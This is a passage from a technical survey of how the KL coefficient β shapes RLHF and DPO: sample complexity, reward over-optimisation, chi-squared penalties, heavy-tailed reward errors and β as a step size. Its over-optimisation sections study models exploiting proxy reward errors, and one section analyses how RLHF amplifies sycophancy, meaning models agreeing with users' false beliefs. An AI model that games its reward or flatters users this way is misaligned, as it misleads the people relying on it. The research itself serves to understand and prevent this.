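The results so far treat a whole response as one choice. Liu extends them to problems in which each action leads to a new state and the KL penalty applies at every step. H is the effective number of steps, equal to 1/(1−γ) when each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and K is the number of combinations of state and action. The learner knows the rewards but not the probabilities of moving between states, and it can sample the next state for any combination.

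The learner estimates these probabilities from N draws per combination, then computes the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were correct. The total number of draws that it needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{KH^3}{\varepsilon\max(\varepsilon,\beta)}.$$

Liu proves that when ε is at most about min(H, H²/β), no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even one that chooses each draw after seeing the previous results. The slow and fast rates again coincide at ε = β. The best previous guarantee at the fast rate grew as H⁵, so it was unclear whether benefiting from the penalty meant a worse dependence on problem length. The new bound grows as H³, as it does without a penalty.

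Errors accumulate as H³ because a policy may return many times to a state whose estimated transitions are wrong, and the same error then counts on each visit. When Liu unrolled the loops in a test problem so that no state could recur, the exact error constant grew roughly as H² instead.

For large N, Liu also derives the size of the gap, including its constant. N times the expected gap approaches

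$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{tr}(W\Sigma),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors in the estimated action values. W weights these errors by how often the optimal policy visits each state and by how evenly it divides its choices there. This is the variance formula again, added up over the steps.

Simulations on small problems agree closely with the theory. In a test problem with H = 40, Liu found that the worst-case gap fell on average as N^(−0.53) in the slow regime and as N^(−1.01) in the fast one. The predicted exponents are −0.5 and −1. On seven problems whose constants spanned four orders of magnitude, the measured gap at N = 1,000,000 was within 2.1% of the value given by the formula.

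The constant also shows how much a particular problem can differ from the worst case, since W is small wherever the optimal policy strongly favours one action. The same happens with preference data in the two-response example, where the true reward difference is 1. By the large-sample formula, reaching an average gap of 0.001 takes about 280 comparisons at β = 0.3, 570 at β = 0.65 and 63 at β = 10. A moderate increase in β can therefore raise the number of comparisons needed for this pair. The claim that a larger β requires fewer comparisons applies to the hardest reward difference at each β, not to every reward difference.

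Liu lists the main restrictions: the state space is small enough to tabulate, the rewards are known, and the learner can sample from any state. Language models fit this setting poorly because adding a token has a known, certain effect on the state, so the transitions need no learning, and the uncertainty lies in the rewards, which Liu takes as given. The theorem supports the general link between curvature and fast rates, but it does not give the number of human comparisons that a language model needs.

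### The price of an easier target

A larger β may require less data only because it moves the target policy closer to the reference policy. Liu proves that the untrained reference policy has a regularised gap of at most H³/(8β). For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 1/(8β), so achieving a gap of 0.01 requires no data once β reaches 12.5.

The optimal regularised policy also loses some true reward. In the two-response example, it earns less than a policy that always picks the better response, by 0.00005 at β = 0.1, 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.48 at β = 10. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce this loss. Ji and colleagues likewise warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not achieve the best ordinary regret.

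A learner that uses the penalty only as a tool would want β low enough that the loss hardly matters. Liu notes that, with a uniform reference policy, the regularised optimum can fall short of the unregularised one by up to βH log A, where A is the number of actions. Guaranteeing a loss of at most ε then requires a β of about ε/(H log A), which is below ε in any problem of interest. This returns the learner to the slow regime, where the requirement is KH³/ε².

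Guaranteeing a small loss requires an even smaller β for text. For a single choice, the loss is at most β log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of the best response. If the best response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, log(1/p) is about 69, so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require a β of about 0.0014. This limit overstates the loss when many other responses are almost as good, as is common with text.

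One reply to the objection is that the penalty may be part of the aim. A developer might want to stay close to the reference policy to preserve fluent or varied writing, or to protect against errors in the learned reward. In that case, the saving in comparisons is real. At β = 1, the reference policy's gap in the example is 0.12, so reaching 0.001 does require learning, and in the worst case it takes on the order of 1,000 comparisons instead of a million.

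The other reply is that the loss can be small at a moderate β if one response is clearly better. In the example, the optimal policy gives up less than 0.001 of reward once β is below about 0.14, whereas the general limit β log(1/p) would require a β of 0.0014 for the same loss. A learner can therefore aim for a regularised gap of 0.001 at the fast rate and lose little reward. The coefficient β has to fall to the level of ε only when responses have similar rewards, and a developer rarely knows in advance how often that happens.

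### When only the top response matters

A clear margin helps even more if the learner only has to identify the best response. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) studies this task using temperature-zero regret, which is how much true reward the learner loses by picking the response with the highest learned reward instead of the best response. This measure does not depend on the probabilities of the other responses.

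Kang assumes that the true reward belongs to the learner's class and that this class is compact (roughly, that finitely many reward functions approximate all of it). Kang also assumes that under every reward function in the class, the best response's reward exceeds that of any other response by at least a fixed amount. After n comparisons of the reference policy's responses, the expected regret is then at most a constant times exp(−cn). Reducing the regret to ε therefore takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons, instead of the 1/ε needed to match the whole regularised policy.

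In the two-response example, the chance that at least half of n votes go to the worse response is at most exp(−0.12n), so 58 comparisons bring the expected loss from picking the majority's choice below 0.001. Getting the average regularised gap below 0.001 at β = 1 takes about 500 comparisons, because the learner must estimate the 73.1% preference rate accurately, not just find that it exceeds one half.

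β plays no part in the result for a fixed dataset. It divides every learned reward by the same number and so cannot change which response ranks first. It does matter when the current policy generates the responses for the next comparisons. Kang proves that the total temperature-zero regret then stays bounded however long training continues, but a smaller β weakens the bound because the policy may rarely produce some informative responses.

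In simulations with six responses per prompt, Kang fitted two curves to the regret from up to 1,000 comparisons, averaged over 200 runs. An exponential explained 87.5% of the variation in log regret, and a curve proportional to 1/n explained 65.6%. In the version with repeated data collection, regret fell almost to zero before round 100 at β values of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

The setup of these simulations favours the theory. Kang went through randomly generated problems until one, the 47th, had a margin of at least 0.2 on every prompt. The learner's class of reward functions also included ties, which the theorem excludes, so the results illustrate the pattern but don't test the theorem under its own assumptions.

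The assumption of a margin is the hardest to defend for language models, because two answers that differ by one word can have almost the same reward, and comparing them gives little information about which is better. Kang suggests interpreting the margin as a difference large enough for people to notice. No system can search every possible text for the highest learned reward, so the result is most relevant when a system generates a few distinct candidates and uses the reward model to pick one.

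## The view that β limits the damage from reward errors

The fast rates above apply to the regularised gap, in which closeness to the reference policy is part of the aim. Many developers value closeness only as protection against errors in the learned reward. Their aim is high true expected reward, and β sets a safety margin. Lambert describes a KL penalty as the most popular guard against over-optimisation in RLHF as of 2026.

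### Why reward errors grow with distance

The reward model has to extrapolate when it scores responses unlike those that people compared. Training moves the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, including some that the reward model scores too high by mistake.

Let R(π) be a policy's true expected reward, r̂ the learned reward, and e = r̂ − r its error. The fitted policy π̂ maximises learned reward minus the penalty, so no comparison policy π_c does better on that objective. Writing r̂ as r + e and rearranging gives

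$$R(\pi_c)-R(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\|\pi_{\rm ref})-\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[e].$$

The terms multiplied by β represent the performance lost by staying close to the reference policy. If a good policy lies far from the reference, a large β keeps the fitted policy from reaching it. The error terms measure how much more the reward model overrates the fitted policy's responses than the comparison policy's. This overrating tends to grow as β falls, because the fitted policy concentrates on responses with high learned reward.

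Coverage determines how large the error can become. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the reward error under a new policy by

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big|\;\le\;s\,\sqrt{C(\pi)},\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right],$$

where s is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. The proof rewrites the average under π as a weighted average under the reference and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. C(π) equals 1 when the policies agree, and C(π) − 1 is their chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions.

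Suppose the reference policy gives a response once in 1,000 attempts and the new policy gives it half the time. Then √C is about 16, so a root-mean-square error of 0.01 can become an error of 0.16. If the reference gives the response once in a million attempts, √C is 500 and the bound is 5, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1.

β does not appear in the bound and affects the error only by changing the policy. Tang and colleagues also include a separate factor for differences between users' prompts and those in the comparison data. This factor multiplies the bound, and no choice of β reduces it.

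### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward

Measuring true quality throughout training would take many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

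The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where a and b are fitted constants. (The paper calls the second constant β, but it is not the KL coefficient.) Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was slower. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

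Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. It raised the proxy score at a given distance, but not the gold score. In their experiment, β could therefore prevent the gold score from declining by keeping the policy short of the peak, but it could not raise the peak. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings, and PPO also limits the size of each update.

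The KL penalty can still prevent a large loss of true reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL coefficient raised it slightly, to 16.81.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. Weaker penalties let the policy move further from the reference model, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With the weakest penalties, the win rate in most runs peaked within the first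 quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to over-optimise almost immediately.

### Why KL controls coverage too weakly

In the rare-response example, reducing the response's probability from one in 1,000 to one in a million multiplied √C by 32 but raised the KL divergence only from 2.8 to 6.2. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the possible reward error grows much faster. A policy can therefore incur a small penalty and still rely on rewards that the data barely constrain.

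*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case against the KL penalty, based on this mismatch. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty lets the optimal policy raise a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(1/β), as given earlier. Adding a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient lowers that limit to about 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, the limit drops from about 22,000 to 11.

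The added penalty changes the link between reward and policy. For a prompt, write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Under the KL penalty alone, the reward is β log z plus a constant. Under the mixed penalty it is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,(z+\log z)+\text{constant}.$$

For a response's probability to rise 1,000-fold, its reward must be 6.9β higher than that of a response whose probability stays the same under the KL penalty, and about 1,006β higher under the mixed penalty. The formula must keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can drive some probabilities to zero, and the reward cannot then be recovered from the policy.

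The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as in DPO. Huang and colleagues therefore replace log z with z + log z in the DPO loss and clip extreme values. They call the result chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO).

### What the chi-squared penalty guarantees

For any comparison policy π_c, χPO's shortfall in true reward is, up to constants, at most

$$s\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}+\beta\,C(\pi_c)+\frac{s^2}{\beta}.$$

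Here s is the root-mean-square error in estimated reward differences on pairs from the reference policy, and it falls as 1/√n with n comparisons. The middle term is the bias from staying close to the reference policy, which rises with β. The last term is the error from over-optimisation, which rises as β falls.

The last term arises because the chi-squared penalty offsets the effect of poor coverage. The reward model can overrate the fitted policy by about s√C(π̂), while the penalty subtracts βC(π̂)/2. The difference is at most s²/(2β), however large C(π̂) is. The KL penalty does not offset the error in this way because it can stay small while C(π̂) becomes very large.

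With s = 0.1 and C(π_c) = 4, the best β is s/√C(π_c) = 0.05, and each term in the bound equals 0.2. At β = 0.5 the bias term is 2, and at β = 0.005 the over-optimisation term is 2. So β still needs tuning, but with a good choice the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the failure of DPO with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response half the time and each of two risky responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The fourth response has the remaining probability. The safe response has reward 1/2, one risky response has reward 1, and the other two responses have reward 0. The learner does not know which risky response has the high reward. For large n, neither risky response appears in the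 comparisons about 14% of the time, and the learner may then assign the high reward to the wrong one.

With n = 1,000 and β = 0.032, in the unlucky case, DPO gives the worthless risky response more than 99.9% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.8% of the time. Raising β to 0.145 reduces DPO's shortfall against the safe response to only 0.03, so this example alone does not show that DPO fails at every β. Huang and colleagues show this with a more elaborate construction, in which a β large enough to prevent over-optimisation causes too much bias. Even at its best β, DPO's error then shrinks exponentially more slowly than χPO's.

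The guarantee's constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on C(π_c) and s, which a developer does not know. Huang and colleagues suggest a β proportional to 1/√n when coverage is unknown. With this choice, the bound grows with C(π_c) instead of its square root. They also prove that when preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, no algorithm can obtain a guarantee based on a single policy's coverage.

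In their experiment, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

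χPO tolerates a small β and long training far better. But the mixed penalty is stronger than the KL penalty at the same β, so equal coefficients do not make the comparison equal. At the usual setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the noise of three runs. The experiment supports χPO as insurance against a badly chosen β more than as a way to a better final model.

Laidlaw and colleagues arrive at the chi-squared divergence from a different assumption. They suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ on the reference policy's responses. Measured in standard deviations, the true improvement over the reference is then at least

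$$\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy improvement}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference. With ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, any proxy improvement above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement. In their language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL. The standard deviation over five runs was 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL, so the results are steadier but hardly higher.

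### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Poor coverage matters less as comparisons accumulate, because s shrinks. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead consider an error that stays in the reward. They write the learned reward U as the sum of true utility V and an error X, and ask how often X takes extreme values under the reference policy.

If V and X are independent and normally distributed, the optimal policy raises expected utility by Var(V)/β. Halving β doubles the gain, even though the learned reward is wrong. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, expected utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. Under these conditions, a weaker penalty is better and there is no over-optimisation.

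Heavy tails reverse this conclusion. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, a learned reward might have mean zero and exceed t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise this probability to 10/t by giving more weight to the responses with rewards above t. This raises the expected learned reward by at least about 10, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence is 0.15 at t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. If the original probability were exp(−t) instead, the KL divergence would approach 10 as t grows.

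If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy has nearly the same utility as that policy. Such policies can therefore achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no gain in utility. Increasing β does not remove them. In the formula for the optimal policy, Z(x) is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

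The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think learned reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, which might let utility rise too. Bounding the reward by clipping it rules out the problem, but can distort a task whose true rewards are heavy-tailed, such as trading stocks.

They then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

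Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually high. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in learned reward. This is reassuring for those models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so its experiments used an artificially heavy-tailed training signal.

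Independent, light-tailed errors should not cause over-optimisation, so they do not explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are dependent because the features that inflate a score also make the response worse. In the normal example, utility then changes by (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/β. If Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V), every finite β lowers utility, and a smaller β lowers it more.

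### When the labels themselves are biased

A reward model can also be wrong about ordinary responses that the data cover well. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a smaller KL limit does not correct these errors, since the policy still maximises the wrong objective within that limit. It recommends improving the reward first.

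Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, is a case in point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when optimisation makes it more common. Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their formulas need converting. For a trait g(x,y) of the responses to a prompt, the optimal policy changes the trait's average by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)},$$

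where r is the learned reward. When β is large, the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. Sycophancy then increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.2 more than every correction. The optimal policy agrees 30.4% of the time at β = 10, 34% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 0.1. A larger β reduces the damage, but no finite value removes it. More comparisons from the same raters don't help, because the reward model has learned their preferences correctly.

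Whether sycophancy rises or falls can also depend on β. Suppose 99% of agreeing responses score 0.1 below the corrections and 1% score 3 above them. At β = 10, sycophancy falls slightly because agreeing responses have a lower average reward. At β = 1, the few high scores raise the average of exp(r/β) enough that sycophancy rises. A developer who tests only with a strong penalty can therefore miss a problem that appears under a weaker one.

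Shapira and colleagues tested how common such reward gaps are by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they instructed a model to generate 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored the responses with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Because the model was instructed to agree or correct, the gaps may differ from those among a reference policy's natural responses.

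They increased optimisation pressure by sampling more responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, not by varying β. Sycophancy rose on questions where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward and leaving β unchanged. They subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with false beliefs. To calculate the penalty, they divide the average of exp(r/β) for agreeing responses by the average for correcting responses, then multiply the logarithm of that ratio by β. The penalty is zero if agreement has no advantage on this measure, and 0.2 at every β in the example with a constant gap. They prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the reference, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum. They have not tested the method in training,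 where it would need a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as well.

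## The view that β acts as a step size in DPO

The theorems so far describe a policy at the minimum of its loss or the maximum of its objective. Real training stops sooner, in DPO typically after one pass through the data. How far the policy has moved by then depends on the size of each update, which β scales. Kruzhilov argues that experiments that vary only β therefore mix two effects, and that some of what looks like a weaker or stronger pull toward the reference policy is actually faster or slower training.

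Published descriptions disagree about the direction of β's effect. Rafailov and colleagues present β as the strength of the pull toward the reference, so a smaller β should let the policy move further. *SP²DPO* (2026) instead describes a larger β as producing stronger updates and a smaller β as keeping the policy closer to the reference. Each description fits one part of the gradient.

### Two effects of β on the gradient

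For one pair, the DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}}{\partial \Delta}=-\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

To get the gradient for the policy's parameters, multiply this number by the gradient of the margin, ∇Δ. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the pair's margin by about

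$$\eta\,g^2\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),\qquad g=\|\nabla_\theta\Delta\|.$$

In the DPO gradient, β scales every update and also appears inside the logistic factor σ(−βΔ), where it determines how quickly a pair's contribution shrinks as the margin Δ grows. This factor is one half at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and falls towards zero as the policy learns to prefer y_w. It reaches 0.1 at a margin of 2.2/β, which is 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore makes the first update ten times smaller, but the pair keeps contributing substantially up to a margin ten times larger.

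The logistic factor also gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the method could cause the language model to degenerate. DPO's gradient can be computed exactly for each pair, whereas PPO has to estimate its KL penalty from samples.

### Where training stops

If a pair appears in the data with only one label, its loss has no finite minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. Something other than the loss must end the learning. Kruzhilov represents it by a tolerance τ, which combines gradient noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. In this model, a pair stops moving when βσ(−βΔ) falls to τ, which gives a final margin of

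$$\Delta_{\rm stop}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big)\qquad\text{for }\beta>2\tau.$$

The gradient is largest at the start, when it equals β/2. If β is at most 2τ, the gradient never exceeds the tolerance and the policy does not move, so Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. The final margin then rises with β to a peak at about 4.6τ, where it is 0.28/τ. Beyond the peak it declines, because pairs saturate at ever smaller margins. With τ = 0.01:

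| β | Gradient at the start | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.046 | 0.023 | 27.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.8 |

When people disagree about a pair, the loss has a finite minimum, but training stops before reaching it because of the tolerance τ. In the two-response example, 73.1% of labels favour the better response, so the average gradient is −β(0.731 − σ(βΔ)). With τ = 0.01, the policy does not move unless β exceeds 0.043. The margin reaches 5.4 instead of the optimal 10 at β = 0.1, and 1.8 instead of the optimal 2 at β = 0.5. A small β can therefore increase parameter error even with unlimited comparisons, an effect that the bound by Chowdhury and colleagues does not cover.

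The tolerance τ depends on the learning rate η. The same gradient moves the margin further at a higher learning rate, so doubling η halves τ. Under the model, the peak then occurs at half the previous β and is twice as high. Because the peak shifts with the learning rate, no single value of β marks the dead zone in general.

### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested these predictions by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with about 36,000 training pairs after filtering. He used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a peak learning rate of 0.0002 in every run. The main comparison covered four values of β, with five random seeds each.

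The first gradients were proportional to β, as the formula requires. Their average size divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% while β varied by a factor of 20. The final KL divergence from the reference policy did not consistently rise or fall as β increased. It was 0.04, 0.35, 0.83 and 0.54 per token at β = 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01. A value of 0.83 means that the tokens the policy generates are typically 2.3 times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

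A denser sweep with one to five seeds per value shows the whole curve:

| β | Mean margin on held-out pairs | KL per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 120 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0.02 |

Kruzhilov infers a tolerance τ of about 0.0006 from the position of the peak. With this value, the formula gives roughly the right shape but overestimates the height. It predicts a margin above 400 at β = 0.0025, where the measured mean is 152, because it describes a ceiling for a single pair. It also puts β = 0.001 inside the dead zone, although the policy trained at that value clearly moved. Because the estimate of τ comes from the same sweep, the agreement in shape shows only that the model is consistent with those data.

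Above about 0.003, a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference, as the usual interpretation predicts. The values that developers normally use for DPO, roughly 0.01 to 0.2, all lie on this side of the peak. The results of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in which weaker penalties let DPO move further, do too. In this sweep, the usual interpretation failed only at very small β. With SGD and a much lower learning rate, the peak would move to a larger β and could reach the normal range.

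### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far in log-odds. When β is very small, the loss stays near its starting value of log 2, or 0.693, unless the margins become huge. A lower loss at a different β therefore does not show that the policy has learned more.

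Kruzhilov demonstrated this with two settings on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons based on AI feedback. He halved the learning rate when he doubled β, so their product stayed the same. The table gives results after six passes through the data, averaged over four seeds.

| | β = 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | β = 0.02, learning rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
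| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-controlled | 48.6% | 62.4% |

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers. Here the judge was another Qwen model. Two settings with identical-looking loss curves differed nearly threefold in KL divergence and by 14 percentage points in win rate. The policy that stayed closer to the reference had the higher win rate. That would fit over-optimisation, but the comparison does not show how far the policy had moved from the reference when quality began to fall.

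The losses agree because βΔ converges to the same value in both runs. At first the margins grow at the same speed, so βΔ is larger and the loss falls faster in the run with the larger β. That run's pairs also saturate sooner, so the other run's loss catches up. The losses were 0.573 and 0.566 after half a pass, and they stayed within 0.005 of each other from the end of the first pass.

Runs with the same product of β and learning rate can still differ in loss and KL divergence. On HelpSteer3, a matched pair of runs had nearly equal validation losses but a tenfold difference in KL divergence. On Anthropic's dialogues, which have noisier labels, the losses differed by up to 0.03 and the KL divergence by a factor of two to three. Each comparison used a single seed.

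### A loss that separates the two effects

Kruzhilov proposes subtracting the starting value from the DPO loss and dividing by β:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm centred}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}-\log 2}{\beta}=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}.$$

This is the centred-softplus loss, named after the softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)). Its gradient with respect to the margin Δ is −σ(−βΔ), so it starts at −1/2 for every β. The β inside the logistic function still determines when a pair saturates.

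For any fixed β above zero, the centred loss has the same minimiser as the DPO loss, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number doesn't change which of two policies has the lower loss. The two losses rank policies differently only in the limit as β approaches zero, where the DPO loss becomes constant and the centred loss becomes −Δ/2.

With the centred loss and the same tolerance, the final margin is (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ). For τ = 0.01, this gives 230, 100, 46 and 9.2 at the four values of β in the earlier table. The dead zone and the peak disappear, and a smaller β always allows a larger margin if training lasts long enough to reach it.

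Under SGD, the centred loss with a learning rate of βη gives exactly the same updates as the DPO loss with a learning rate of η. Kruzhilov therefore does not claim that the centred loss reaches a better optimum or produces a better model than well-tuned DPO. His experiments support this. On UltraFeedback, the centred loss gave win rates of 49.4% at β = 0.01 and 63.4% at β = 0.02, close to those of the matching DPO runs. On HelpSteer3, the two losses did not differ significantly across eight seeds.

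The new loss makes tuning and monitoring easier. A developer can change β without also changing the size of the first updates, and runs with different margins have visibly different losses. In a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02.

The centred runs also help to interpret the 14-point difference in win rate. Both used a learning rate of 0.00001, so they differed only in β. With updates of equal scale, the policy moved further from the reference when β was smaller, which is consistent with the usual interpretation. So β clearly affects both distance and quality even when the step-size effect is removed.

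### Adaptive optimisers and the learning rate

The main objection to the step-size view is that few developers train language models with plain SGD. Most use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. A constant factor of β appears in both and cancels. What prevents complete cancellation is a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, which Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square with β taken out, the update is

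$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon/\beta}.$$

The factor β matters only when ε/β is comparable to √v or larger. Kruzhilov estimates from training logs that Adam's updates fall to half their full size at a β of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. He puts this threshold at about 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2. Both estimates are for the start of training, and the thresholds drop by a factor of ten or more as the gradients grow. With AdamW, policies trained at β = 10⁻⁶ and below stayed close to the reference, while one trained at 0.001 clearly learned.

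For β between 0.01 and 0.2, Adam removes almost all of β's direct scaling of the gradient. β is therefore largely a step size under SGD at a fixed learning rate, but not in DPO as most people train it. The β inside the logistic function still matters under Adam because it changes how much each preference pair counts relative to the others.

The other way to compensate is to retune the learning rate. Under SGD, making it proportional to 1/β cancels the front factor. Kruzhilov accepts both points but replies that the compensation lies outside the loss, so a developer must know to make it. Searching over the learning rate and β together partly addresses this. In *AdaDPO*, for example, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) ran DPO at all 16 combinations of four learning rates and four values of β.

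Other losses need a different correction. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) minimises (Δ − 1/(2β))², so its gradient with respect to Δ is −1/β at the start of training. Under SGD, lowering β therefore makes the first updates larger in IPO and smaller in DPO. A sweep over β at one learning rate could favour opposite ends of the range for the two methods, for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

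### Gradients on chosen and rejected responses

β multiplies the log-ratios of both responses, and Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, argue that this makes DPO unstable. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen response, π⁺, and the rejected response, π⁻. In terms of the margin, the results are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}}{\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{\pi^+},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}}{\partial\pi^-}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{\pi^-}.$$

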